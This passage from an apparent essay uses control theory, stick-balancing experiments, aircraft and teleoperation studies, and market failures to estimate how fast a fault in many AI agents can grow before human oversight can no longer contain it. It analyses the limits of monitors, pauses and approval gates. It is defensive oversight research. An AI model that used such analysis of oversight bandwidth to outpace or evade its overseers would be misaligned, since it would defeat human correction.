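The stricter rule is needed mainly because, as Åström states, every linear time-invariant loop with a deviation growing at rate p and a delay τ amplifies disturbances of some frequency by at least e^(pτ). At pτ = 0.33, the smallest possible peak is 1.4, which still permits a comfortable phase margin of about 42 degrees. At pτ = 2, even the best possible corrector amplifies some disturbances more than sevenfold.

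Balancing a stick on a hand illustrates the gap between the theoretical and practical limits. A stick of length ℓ falls with a growth rate of √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration of gravity, so shorter sticks fall faster. Åström takes 0.07 seconds as the delay of the human nervous system and concludes that a person can robustly balance sticks longer than about half a metre. At the theoretical limit of 2/p, a person could balance a stick just over 1 centimetre long. A camera-based system with a delay of 0.02 seconds could robustly balance one as short as 4 centimetres.

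Stein explains the same difficulty with Bode's integral. For a self-amplifying system, the integral rises from zero in proportion to the growth rate, so the loop has to amplify disturbances more than it reduces them. His main example is the X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers accepted some instability because it made the aircraft more efficient at supersonic speed. At lower speeds, the lift acted further forward and the instability became severe. A small change in pitch could grow at a rate of up to 6 per second, doubling about every 0.12 seconds.

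According to Stein, the X-29's sensors were reliable up to about 120 radians per second, the airflow over its control surfaces responded predictably up to about 100, and the actuators that moved those surfaces worked reliably up to about 70. The fuselage began to bend at about 40, which was also roughly the limit at which the computers could pass on a signal accurately. This limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second, less than seven times the growth rate of a deviation. American military specifications required a phase margin of 45 degrees. Several design teams using advanced methods failed to reach it, and the best loop that Stein could derive from Bode's integral had 35 degrees, so the X-29 needed an exemption to fly.

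Åström gets almost the same margin, 36 degrees, from a calculation of a few lines, which he says could have saved millions of dollars. Stein concludes that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate. If delay alone limits the bandwidth to 1/τ, then pτ can be at most about 0.1, which is stricter than Åström's rule. A team dealing with a fault that doubles every hour would then have less than nine minutes to notice it, decide, act and see the action take effect.

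A control loop that contains a self-amplifying deviation must also keep running. Stein writes that if the controller fails on an aircraft like the X-29, "you eject or you die". The X-29 carried three digital control channels and three simpler analogue ones as a backup. A system that decides by majority vote needs 2f + 1 channels to keep working after f failures. Human oversight of a self-amplifying fault is also vulnerable to interruptions. An eight-hour gap adds a fixed amount of damage if the fault is a steady drift, but a fault that doubles every hour becomes 256 times as large, and the response that contained it before the gap may no longer work.

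### Predicting across the delay

The 2/p theorem applies to a corrector that must work for every delay from zero to the maximum. A corrector that knows the exact delay and growth rate can exceed this limit by calculating what has happened since the report. The refund supervisor did a simple version of this by tracking corrections that the reports did not yet show. When the deviation is growing, the corrector must also account for that growth, so it multiplies the reported deviation by e^(pτ), subtracts the effect of the corrections already under way, and responds to the result as if it were a current observation.

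Mirkin describes several versions of this method. Otto Smith proposed the first in 1957. It does not work for self-amplifying deviations, because disturbances keep growing whatever the rest of the corrector does. Later designs avoid this problem by recalculating the prediction from a limited window of past corrections. In theory, they can stabilise a system with a known delay of any length.

In practice, errors in the prediction grow by the same factor as the deviation. Suppose a fault doubles every hour and reports arrive five hours late, so that pτ is 3.5 and the delay is well above the 2/p limit. A report of 100 corrupted records means there are now 3,200, before allowing for any repairs. If the count was wrong by 5 records, the prediction is wrong by 160. If the fault doubles every 55 minutes instead of 60, the true number is nearly 4,400. Any new fault that begins after the report also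 grows for five hours before a correction based on later reports can reach it.

Using a predictor does not avoid the amplification by e^(pτ) either. Åström links this amplification to how accurate a corrector's model of the system must be. With a delay of five doubling times, the peak amplification is at least 32, so a model error of about 3 percent at the wrong frequency can destabilise the loop. With a delay of one doubling time, the error needed is 50 percent. A security team that has just discovered a new fault in a group of AI agents cannot model them to within a few percent, as engineers sometimes can with an aircraft.

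Predictors are also sensitive to errors in the expected delay. Mirkin shows this even for a system that does not amplify its own deviations. As the designer makes the predictor more aggressive, the phase margin stays at a respectable 60 degrees or more, but the delay margin shrinks towards zero. At one point, a tiny increase in gain cuts the tolerable extra delay from 1.4 times the expected delay to 0.67 times. A loop tuned this way can also become unstable if reports arrive earlier than expected. A human team could not rely on such a predictor, because the team's response may take ten minutes one day and an hour the next.

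Correctors that change their rule over time can also exceed the 2/p limit. Middleton and Miller cite earlier work by Miller and Davison, who proved that a linear corrector whose rule varies periodically can achieve any delay margin, even for a self-amplifying system. The method depends on estimating the system's state and predicting its future within a limited time, and Mirkin considers it not very practical. The growth by e^(pτ) is harder to avoid than the 2/p limit, because it happens before any correction based on the report can take effect.

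### Limited corrective force

The linear equations allow a corrector to respond with any strength, but a real team can repair only so many records in an hour. Suppose correction can remove at most U per unit of time. Once the team is working at full capacity, the deviation follows

x′(t) = p · x(t) − U

It shrinks only if it is smaller than U/p. A deviation that begins at size x₀ has already grown to x₀ · e^(pτ) when the first correction takes effect, so the team can recover only if

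x₀ < (U/p) · e^(−pτ)

If the number of corrupted records doubles every hour and a team can repair 60 an hour, the team can contain the fault if it starts work immediately and there are no more than 86 corrupted records. With a one-hour delay, it can recover only if the fault began with 43 or fewer, and with a three-hour delay, 10 or fewer. After an eight-hour night with nobody on duty, a single corrupted record has become 256, which produce about 177 new ones an hour, nearly three times as many as the team can repair.

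Hiring more people helps much less than responding earlier. Twice as many staff can recover from a fault twice as large, which is the same benefit as cutting the delay by one doubling time, or one hour in this example. To offset the eight-hour overnight delay, the organisation would need 256 times as many people.

The formula assumes that correctors repair the damage while the source of the growth remains active. A pause that stops every affected agent reduces p to zero, but if the pause misses a few, the fault keeps growing from a smaller base.

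Stein says in general terms that limited control can stabilise a self-amplifying system only within a certain region. A simulation of the X-29 shows how abruptly the region can end. The aircraft followed small commands, although it overshot by about 100 percent. As the commands became larger, the control surfaces reached their maximum speed, and a very small further increase sent the aircraft out of control. A prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter, whose deviations grew about half as fast as those of the X-29, crashed while landing in February 1989. Stein cites media reports that blamed its control laws, which became unstable when the control surfaces could not move fast enough. An oversight team may likewise handle small faults and then lose control of one that is only slightly larger, so a good record with small faults is weak evidence that the team can contain large ones.

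### Many deviations and one corrector

Even a corrector with no delay and unlimited force needs enough information. Suppose an overseer knows only that the number of corrupted records lies within a range 100 wide. After one doubling time, the range has grown to 200. One bit of information, the answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question, halves it to 100 again. The overseer therefore needs one bit per doubling time just to keep the uncertainty from growing.

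The data-rate theorem makes this precise. Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and separately Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, proved versions of it in 2004. It states that a corrector can keep a linear system within bounds only if the information rate of the loop exceeds the total number of doublings per second, added up over all the modes that grow by themselves:

R > p₁/ln 2 + p₂/ln 2 + …

Here R is in bits per second, and each term is the number of times one mode doubles per second. The limit applies even if the corrector encodes and uses every bit perfectly. Deviations that fade or merely accumulate add nothing to the total. A constant delay does not change the required rate, but it multiplies the remaining errors by e^(pτ).

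To apply the theorem to people, we need to estimate how fast a person can turn information into action. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put this rate at about 10 bits per second. They count how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task. For example, a skilled typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters.

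Other activities give similar results. A record-holder in blindfolded Rubik's cube solving inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the solver took in roughly 12 bits per second. Zheng and Meister list rates from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The senses take in about a billion bits per second, but nearly all of this has no effect on what a person does. An overseer with a larger dashboard therefore sees more but may not be able to act on more.

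Suppose one person oversees 10,000 agents, each with an independent, self-amplifying deviation. At 10 bits per second, each agent receives on average a thousandth of a bit per second. By the theorem, the person can contain the deviations only if they double no faster than once every 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The limit would be about 34 minutes with the lowest value in Zheng and Meister's list and a little over 3 minutes with the highest.

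This calculation makes several assumptions that favour the overseer. It assumes that the overseer takes no breaks and has no other work, that the observations arrive in the most efficient form, and that every bit goes to the agent that needs it. It also requires only that the deviations stay within some bounds, which may be far too wide to be acceptable. Many real forms of review carry much less information. A reviewer who gives one yes-or-no verdict every 30 seconds supplies at most one-thirtieth of a bit per second. If these verdicts were the only correction, the 10,000 deviations could stay bounded only if they doubled no faster than once every three and a half days.

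The overseer's task is harder, however, when the agents' deviations are independent. If all the agents have the same fault, growing at the same rate, the overseer may be able to treat it as one deviation and correct them all with one instruction. If only a hundred of the agents have growing deviations and the overseer knows which ones, each deviation can double every 10 seconds and still be contained. Identifying those agents also takes information. A hundred overseers could together supply 1,000 bits per second, but only if they divided up the agents without duplicating work or needing to consult each other.

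The human estimate may also depend on the equipment. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) interprets the 10 bits per second as the rate at which people form and select distinctions that matter to a task and turn them into results. It notes that all existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies and a fixed interface. Caltech's article *Thinking Slowly* reports that Zheng and Meister expect a direct brain-computer connection to run at the same rate. If they are right, better equipment could shorten the delay between a decision and its effect but would not help one person make many more decisions.

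Delay and information rate limit different kinds of oversight. The X-29's deviations doubled nearly nine times a second, so correcting them requires about 9 bits per second, just within the estimate for one person. Yet Stein did not expect a pilot to fly it for long without automatic assistance. Åström's nervous delay of 0.07 seconds gives a pτ of 0.42, above the 0.33 he considers safe. If 10,000 agents have independent deviations that double every ten minutes, a person who responds within one minute would be fast enough to correct any one of them. But correcting all of them would require about 17 bits per second, more than the estimate for one person.

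## Experiments: people controlling systems through a delay

Stick balancing, Åström's example of a self-amplifying deviation, is also a good way to test whether the product pτ determines whether a person can keep control. The stick's length sets p, and a computer simulation can add any delay between a person's hand movement and its effect on the stick.

### Balancing a virtual stick

In *Virtual stick balancing*, Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019) asked 27 people to balance a simulated stick by moving a computer mouse. The stick always looked 23 centimetres long on the screen, but it fell faster when its simulated length was shorter. After ten minutes of practice with a 5-metre stick, each person tried different lengths, in steps that shrank from one metre to about 6 centimetres, to find the shortest they could balance. A length counted as balanced if the person kept the stick within 20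 degrees of vertical for 20 seconds in at least one of five attempts. The experimenters then repeated the search with added delay, which they increased in 50-millisecond steps up to 300 milliseconds.

The equipment itself added 122 milliseconds of delay, mostly from the screen's response time and the smoothing of the mouse signal. To measure the human delay, the experimenters made the stick vanish for half a second and timed the first clear correction after it reappeared. This took 270 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than the 258 milliseconds the same people needed to choose between two buttons. Depending on how much delay the experimenters added, the total ranged from 392 to 692 milliseconds.

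The shortest stick that people could balance grew with the square of the total delay. For 21 of the 27 participants, a curve of this form with one adjustable number had an R² above 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit. The theory predicts this relationship because a stick's growth rate, p, is inversely proportional to the square root of its length. If the delay, τ, doubles, the stick has to be four times as long to keep pτ the same.

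| Added delay (ms) | Total delay (ms) | Theoretical shortest stick (m) | Shortest stick for an average participant (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 392 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 442 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 492 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 150 | 542 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| 200 | 592 | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| 250 | 642 | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| 300 | 692 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

The last column is calculated from the average error margin that Kovacs and colleagues report, and individuals differed a good deal. The lengths are much longer than a broomstick because the computer added so much delay. With the human delay of 270 milliseconds alone, the theoretical limit would be about 54 centimetres.

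### Where the limit comes from

Let x be the stick's angle from vertical. A uniform stick of length L that nobody corrects follows x″ = p²·x, with p = √(3g/2L). (Åström's slightly lower rate, √(g/ℓ), is the one for a stick with all its mass at the top.) Kovacs and colleagues model the person as a corrector that responds to the angle and to the speed of the fall, both one delay late:

x″(t) = p²·x(t) − k·x(t−τ) − h·x′(t−τ)

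The two gains, k and h, measure how strongly the person reacts to the angle and to the speed. As with the refund agent, the limit follows from asking when a swing of constant size, x(t) = cos(ωt), can satisfy the equation. It can if h has a suitable value and

k = (p² + ω²) · cos(ωτ)

The largest value on the right side is the upper limit for k. To hold the stick up at all, k must also exceed p². For slow swings, cos(ωτ) is close to 1 − (ωτ)²/2, which gives approximately

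k = p² + ω² · (1 − p²τ²/2)

This limit is above p² only if pτ is below √2, or about 1.41. At larger values of pτ, faster swings lower the limit further, and any gain large enough to hold the stick up makes the swings grow. Substituting the stick's growth rate for p gives L > (3/4)gτ², the formula used for the table's third column.

The value 1.41, a delay of about two doubling times, lies between the bound of 1 for a corrector that responds only to the size of a deviation and the bound of 2 for every fixed linear corrector. The comparison with the lower bound is slightly inexact because that bound assumes a deviation without momentum. Someone who ignored a stick's speed could not balance it at any delay, because the stick would keep swinging past the vertical.

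### Why people do worse than the limit

Every participant needed a longer stick than the theory requires. For the average error margin, the stick had to be about 2.8 times the theoretical minimum length, which puts pτ at about 0.85. The best participant reached about 1.1 and the worst 0.67. The average participant could therefore balance a stick whose lean would grow at most 2.3-fold during the delay, while the theoretical limit is 4.1-fold.

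Most of the gap comes from imprecision. At the limit, only one exact combination of gains works. According to the figures in Kovacs and colleagues, a person whose reaction to the angle may be off by 10 percent needs a stick 2.4 times as long as the limit, and one who may be off by 50 percent needs a stick nine times as long. From the lengths people managed, they estimate an average error of at most 14 percent if it was all in the reaction to the angle, or at most 40 percent if it was all in the reaction to speed. The figure for speed is higher partly because the model tolerates larger errors there, though people do find speed harder to judge by eye than position.

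The participants were also beginners, and the nervous system cannot start a new correction until it has finished the last one. But the test was lenient, since one success in five attempts was enough. The delays always came in increasing order, so practice during the hour-long session may have made the longer ones look easier than they were. The average of 0.85 is therefore closer to the most a novice can do than to a level anyone should rely on, and engineers prefer to stay below about 0.33.

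### Waiting and predicting

People correct less continuously than the equation assumes. In *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* (Yoshikawa, Suzuki and colleagues, 2016), people balanced a 50-centimetre pendulum on a cart that they pushed along a rail. In the paper's model, the longest tolerable delay is √(ℓ/g) and the growth rate is √(2g/ℓ), so the product is again 1.41. For this pendulum the limit was 0.226 seconds, barely above 0.22 seconds, the upper estimate for human delay in such tasks. A model in which the person sometimes stops correcting fitted the movements of skilled participants better than a model with constant correction. In the better-fitting model, the person stops pushing while the pendulum is already moving back towards the vertical, which avoids corrections based on old information, and starts again once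 the pendulum begins to fall away.

A person could also try to predict where the stick is now. Nagy, Milton and Insperger (2023), in *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track*, compared two simulated correctors with the movements of 31 people balancing a 90-centimetre stick. One corrector reacted to the delayed position and speed, while the other, a predictor, also used its own recent movements. Prediction allowed a much wider range of gains, but the simpler corrector matched the people better, including the six who had practised for many days. Practice made those six more sensitive to small movements of the stick, and they put less effort into controlling the cart's position.

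An earlier study concluded that experts use prediction when they balance a stick on a fingertip. Nagy and colleagues suggest that this is because depth is hard to see. On a track, where the stick moves only sideways, people have enough information without predicting. People who can compensate for a delay will not necessarily do so.

### Pilot-induced oscillation

In a pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot's corrections come late enough to sustain or enlarge the movement the pilot is trying to stop. This can happen even with a flyable aircraft and a highly skilled pilot, because the instability arises in the control loop they form together.

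In 1977, NASA tested the *Enterprise*, a Space Shuttle prototype, by releasing it from the back of a Boeing 747 to glide down and land. The fifth free flight, flown by the astronaut Fred Haise, was the first meant to land on a concrete runway. Close to the ground, the aircraft began to oscillate in both pitch and roll, which it had not done on the four earlier flights. Smith (1981), in *Analysis of a Longitudinal Pilot-Induced Oscillation*, found from the flight data that the pilot was moving the hand controller back and forth through up to 20 degrees at 3 to 3.5 radians per second, or about one full cycle every two seconds. In the simplest delayed loop, a cycle at the edge of stability lasts four times as long as the delay, which would put the total delay of pilot and aircraft at around half a second. This estimate is rough because an aircraft has dynamics of its own.

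The stick movements also exceeded a limit on how fast the pitch controls could respond. When this happens, the response falls further behind the command, and the pilot has even less reason to think the correction is working. Smith studied the pilot's inputs, this rate limit and the time delays together because each affects how much of the others the control loop can tolerate.

Simulator tests came close to showing that delay was the cause, which a single flight could not do. Two astronauts, two research pilots and an engineer flew an air-to-air tracking task, chosen because it tends to provoke oscillation, while the experimenters varied the delay. Oscillations appeared when the added delay was about as long as the one in the *Enterprise*. They became more frequent with more delay and disappeared with less.

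Powers reports in *Low-Speed Longitudinal Orbiter Flying Qualities* that new procedures later made the Shuttle easier to land, and that engineers added an adaptive filter to the stick to make any oscillation less severe. Neither change depended on finding better pilots. An easier landing probably helps because a pilot who has to hit a precise spot reacts more strongly to small errors, which raises the gain.

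### Move and wait

Operators of remote machinery found a way to work with much longer delays. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how long people took to do a simple task with a remote manipulator whose response was delayed by up to about three seconds. They were interested in work in space, where a signal to the moon and back by relay satellite takes five to six seconds. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, extended the experiments to more complex tasks. Most operators worked out the same method without instruction. They made a movement, waited until they could see its full result, and then made the next one.

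This method cannot cause the oscillations described above, because no correction is still on its way when the operator decides on the next. The price is time, and Ferrell could predict it accurately from data taken without any delay. *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation* gives a formula for it, which in simplified form is

total time = time spent moving and grasping + number of moves × (reaction time + delay)

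Suppose a task requires 12 seconds of movement, split into eight moves, and the operator's reaction time is 0.2 seconds. The task takes about 14 seconds without delay and about 42 seconds with a delay of 3.5 seconds. The total time rises linearly with the delay.

*Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) checked this with a more capable manipulator that copied the movements of the operator's arm and hand. Black produced a 3.5-second delay by running one video tape through two recorders, the first recording the scene and the second playing it back. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and lowered a plate over a peg. Completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits. The delay added the most time during final positioning, which needed the most precision and therefore the most small moves.

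The pattern is less regular at delays below a second. In *Telesurgery of Microscopic Micromanipulator System "NeuRobot" in Neurosurgery*, operators carried out a short task with a surgical robot at several delays. The table shows their average times in seconds.

| Delay | First session | Third session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 63.5 |
| 100 ms | 62 | 60 |
| 300 ms | 73 | 66 |
| 500 ms | 96 | 82 |
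| 700 ms | 157 | 107 |

The first session without delay was slow because the operators were still getting used to the robot. After that, a delay of 100 milliseconds made no visible difference, while 700 milliseconds increased the time taken by well over half, even after practice. The group was small, and each no-delay average came from four results. Practice clearly helped at the longest delay, but *High-Level Teleoperation System for Aerial Exploration of Indoor Environments* cites work by Held and colleagues, who found that people essentially cannot adapt their sense of movement to delays as short as 0.3 seconds. Both findings can be true if people learn a better way of working but never come to feel that the delayed arm is their own.

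The delay at which people start alternating between moving and waiting for feedback differs between studies. In *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, many switched at 200 to 300 milliseconds. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, people steered a robot arm along a path marked by gates and switched when the delay exceeded about 1.5 seconds. Pausing kept them accurate but made them slower. When the experimenters prevented pausing by setting a 90-second limit and signalling when the arm should pass each gate, errors kept rising with the delay, and some participants could not finish in time.

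Waiting works only if the controlled system holds still in the meantime. A manipulator stops when its operator stops, and a block stays where it is, but a stick being balanced keeps falling. Tani (1980), in *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation with Compensation for Moving Target*, studied an intermediate case, undersea work where the current moves the vehicle or the object. Tani had a computer measure the object's motion and add it to the manipulator's, so that the operator could work as if the object were at rest. This cut the time for moving pegs by 26 to 41 percent and made tracing a rectangle two and a half times as accurate, but did not significantly help with turning a valve. The method required knowing the object's motion in advance, which Tani expected to be difficult in practice.

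An approval gate or a reliable pause stops an AI agent from acting, so a person can wait for feedback before the agent's next step. By the formula, if a task needs 200 approvals and each takes five minutes, the agent spends nearly 17 hours waiting.

### A fast reflex and a slow planner

A person riding a mountain bike on a trail has to react to bumps immediately and steer accurately around trees. No single nerve pathway is good at both, because a nerve of a given thickness can hold a few large, fast fibres or many small, slow ones that together carry more detail. In *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, Nakahira, Liu and colleagues modelled this trade-off mathematically and tested part of the model with a driving game.

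In the model, disturbances push the rider off the trail, and the deviation accumulates but does not feed on itself. If corrections arrive T time steps late and carry R bits per step, the worst error, measured in units of the largest disturbance, is at least

(T + 1) + 1/(2^R − 1)

Each extra step of delay adds a full unit. The second term comes from coarse corrections, and it shrinks from 1 with one bit to 0.33 with two and 0.03 with five. A corrector that learns of disturbances only after they hit should therefore be fast, even if its corrections are coarse. If the rider can see a disturbance far enough ahead, the delay term disappears and only the accuracy of the corrections matters.

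Four people played the driving game while the experimenters delayed the steering wheel's signal, made it coarser, or did both. Doing both produced an error about equal to the sum of the errors from each alone, as the model predicts. When a finer signal came with a longer delay, as it would in a nerve, people did best at an intermediate setting.

The model also has a planning layer, which uses the view of the trail ahead, and a reflex layer, which corrects for bumps. Nakahira and colleagues calculated that the lowest possible error is smaller when the two layers can differ in speed and accuracy than when they must be alike. The experiment with four drivers did not test this result. The main evidence from real bodies comes from the eye. The reflex that steadies the gaze when the head moves has a delay of about 10 milliseconds and uses about 20,000 thick fibres. Following a moving object with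 the eyes has a delay of about 100 milliseconds and uses about a million thin fibres.

You can check the difference with your own hand. If you wave it while keeping your head still, it starts to blur at one or two cycles per second, but if you hold it still and shake your head, the blur begins only at a much higher frequency. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the six-delay limit implies that tracking stops helping at about 1.7 cycles per second, which is a surprisingly good match for such a crude test.

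According to *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021), the nervous and immune systems both combine a fast, inaccurate layer with a slow, accurate one. Layered oversight of AI would divide the work the same way, with an automatic monitor as the fast layer.

### From half a second to two weeks

In most of these experiments, the experimenters changed the delay themselves and could see what followed, which accident records don't allow. But the experiments tested hand-eye coordination, with delays of a few seconds at most, and a review committee doesn't rely on hand-eye coordination. The ratio of delay to doubling time can still carry over, because it has no units and can be compared across systems whether their times are measured in milliseconds or weeks.

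Suppose a committee's correction takes effect two weeks after a problem starts. At the theoretical limit for stick balancing, the committee could contain a fault that doubles every 7 days. At the average novice's pτ of 0.85, it could contain only faults that take at least about 11 days to double, and at Åström's 0.33, at least 29 days.

The novice's figure probably overestimates what a committee could manage. A person balancing a stick watches one thing without interruption, sees its position updated 60 times a second and knows at once which way to push. A committee may have only a monthly report, and its members may disagree about what it means. But it can also do things the person with the stick can't, such as ask for a forecast, call in help or order a pause.

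## Market records: trading failures faster than human response

Financial exchanges timestamp every trade, often to the millisecond, so when automated trading goes wrong, we can compare how fast the deviation grew with how fast people responded. The deviation here is either a price far from where buyers and sellers would settle with more time, or a holding that a firm never meant to acquire.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

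On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 900 points in less than five minutes and recovered most of the loss in the next fifteen (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012, *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*). That autumn, staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on the crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's main findings and adds an analysis of individual trading accounts.

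According to the joint report, a mutual fund company wanted to protect shares it held against a fall in prices. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, it began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

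Volume turned out to be a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. Fast automated traders bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This "hot potato" trading raised the volume without adding any lasting buyers, and higher volume made the algorithm sell faster. Suppose other business produces V contracts a minute and each contract the algorithm sells changes hands m times within the next minute. If S(n) is the number it sells in minute n, then

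S(n+1) = 0.09 · (V + m · S(n))

With m = 5, sales settle at about 0.16V a minute, nearly twice the 0.09V that the other trading alone would produce. If m is above 11, sales keep growing. Real trading was messier, but the example shows how a rule that looks cautious can amplify its own effects.

The fast traders also had little capacity to hold the contracts they bought. Kirilenko and colleagues identify 16 of them, whose combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts. Slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500. By 2:45, the algorithm had sold about 35,000. Traders who could buy futures while selling the underlying shares absorbed much of the imbalance, and their share sales spread the fall to the stock market. Then the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price dropped further. At 2:45:28, standing offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent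 of the level at the start of the day.

In a comment letter to the SEC, the exchange operator CME reported that the E-mini's final drop of 12.75 index points took about half a second, with the last 6 points falling in 5 milliseconds. The sales in those 5 milliseconds came from stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

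At that point, an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It is designed to act when a cascade of stop orders would move the price by more than a set amount, which was 6 points for the E-mini. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. Trading resumed with an auction, and prices steadied, then rose.

Some individual shares kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in several of them, but orders went to other venues with fewer buyers. The table combines times from the joint report and CME Group's account of the day.

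| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's algorithm starts selling |
| 2:45:28 | Stop Logic pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | E-mini trading resumes |
| 2:45:52 | The New York Stock Exchange slows trading in Procter & Gamble |
| 2:46:10 | It slows trading in Accenture |
| 2:47:15 | Procter & Gamble reaches its low of $39.37 elsewhere |
| 2:47:54 | Accenture trades at one cent elsewhere |
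| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its price before the drop |

For 13 minutes, a person at the fund could have stopped the algorithm or told it to take the price into account. In the last half second, only an automatic safeguard was fast enough to intervene, and people had chosen in advance what would trigger it and how long it would last.

### Disputes over the cause

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders' holdings rose and fell with prices in the same way as on the three previous days, even as the market collapsed. A supervisor watching any one of them for unusual behaviour might therefore have seen nothing wrong. The data cover only completed trades, so they cannot show whether these traders withdrew offers to buy.

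Nanex, a market data company, disputed the fund's role. According to Golub and colleagues' summary of its analysis, a flood of price quotes delayed the New York Stock Exchange's data feed and set off a self-reinforcing fall. This explanation also depends on delay, since traders would have been reacting to old prices. Nanex argued that the fund's algorithm made most of its sales after the low, which fits the joint report's figures, since about 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold at 2:45. Nanex also argued that the algorithm waited for buyers instead of forcing sales through. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, which found that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which accept the best price available at once.

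In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating E-mini prices, including on the day of the crash, by placing large orders and cancelling them before they could trade. Sarao pleaded guilty the following year, but how much his manipulation contributed to the crash remains disputed. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit" and also pointed to bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers.

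I would put most weight on the combination of a large, price-blind seller and intermediaries with little capacity.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its software. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), reconstructs the failure in detail. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

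The fault was in a router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. The old function had relied on a counter to stop it when a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders and kept sending them after the customers' orders had been filled.

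Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

From 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that named the router and the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account, but the account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from. Their monitoring screen had no automatic alarms, did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Much of the loop delay therefore came after people had noticed the problem, while they worked out its cause.

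In one attempt at a repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still had the old function, so incoming orders now activated it there too. If the router divided orders equally among its eight servers, this could have sent eight times as many orders to the faulty function.

The correction was late and made the deviation grow faster. Unlike the bather in the shower, Knight's staff had also misdiagnosed the problem, so removing the new code would have been a mistake even at 9:31. Delay made the mistake more likely, because the faulty trading cost an average of about $10 million a minute while they investigated. They were also testing repairs on a system still connected to the market. Disconnecting it would have let them find the cause without adding to the loss, and the SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to do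 so.

Knight's unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced the limit. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. An automatic stop tied to the limit could have acted within seconds, without anyone having to know what was wrong.

Knight could also have learned from a smaller failure in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data to generate real quotes. The company fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The 2012 loss nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

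### Price spikes shorter than a reaction time

Much smaller failures are common. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) analysed 18,520 sudden price movements in US shares between 2006 and 2011. In each, the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 percent in total within 1.5 seconds.

Johnson and colleagues compare these times with human reactions. A person needs about a second to notice a danger and physically respond, and even a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to recognise trouble on the board. An earlier version of the paper, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), reports that the pattern of events changes abruptly at about 650 milliseconds for falls and 950 milliseconds for rises. It attributes this to people no longer being able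 to take part at these speeds, which leaves algorithms trading with each other. Under the six-delay limit, someone with a one-second delay could not reduce any fluctuation with a period under six seconds.

Golub and colleagues trace most of the spikes to trading rules instead. US rules generally forbid an exchange to execute a trade at a worse price than the best one available elsewhere, but they protect only the best offer on each exchange. A trader using an *intermarket sweep order* takes those best offers and can then keep trading on one exchange at worse and worse prices, even if other exchanges have better ones. In October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 percent in under 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. Of the 58 trades during the drop, 57 were marked as sweep orders.

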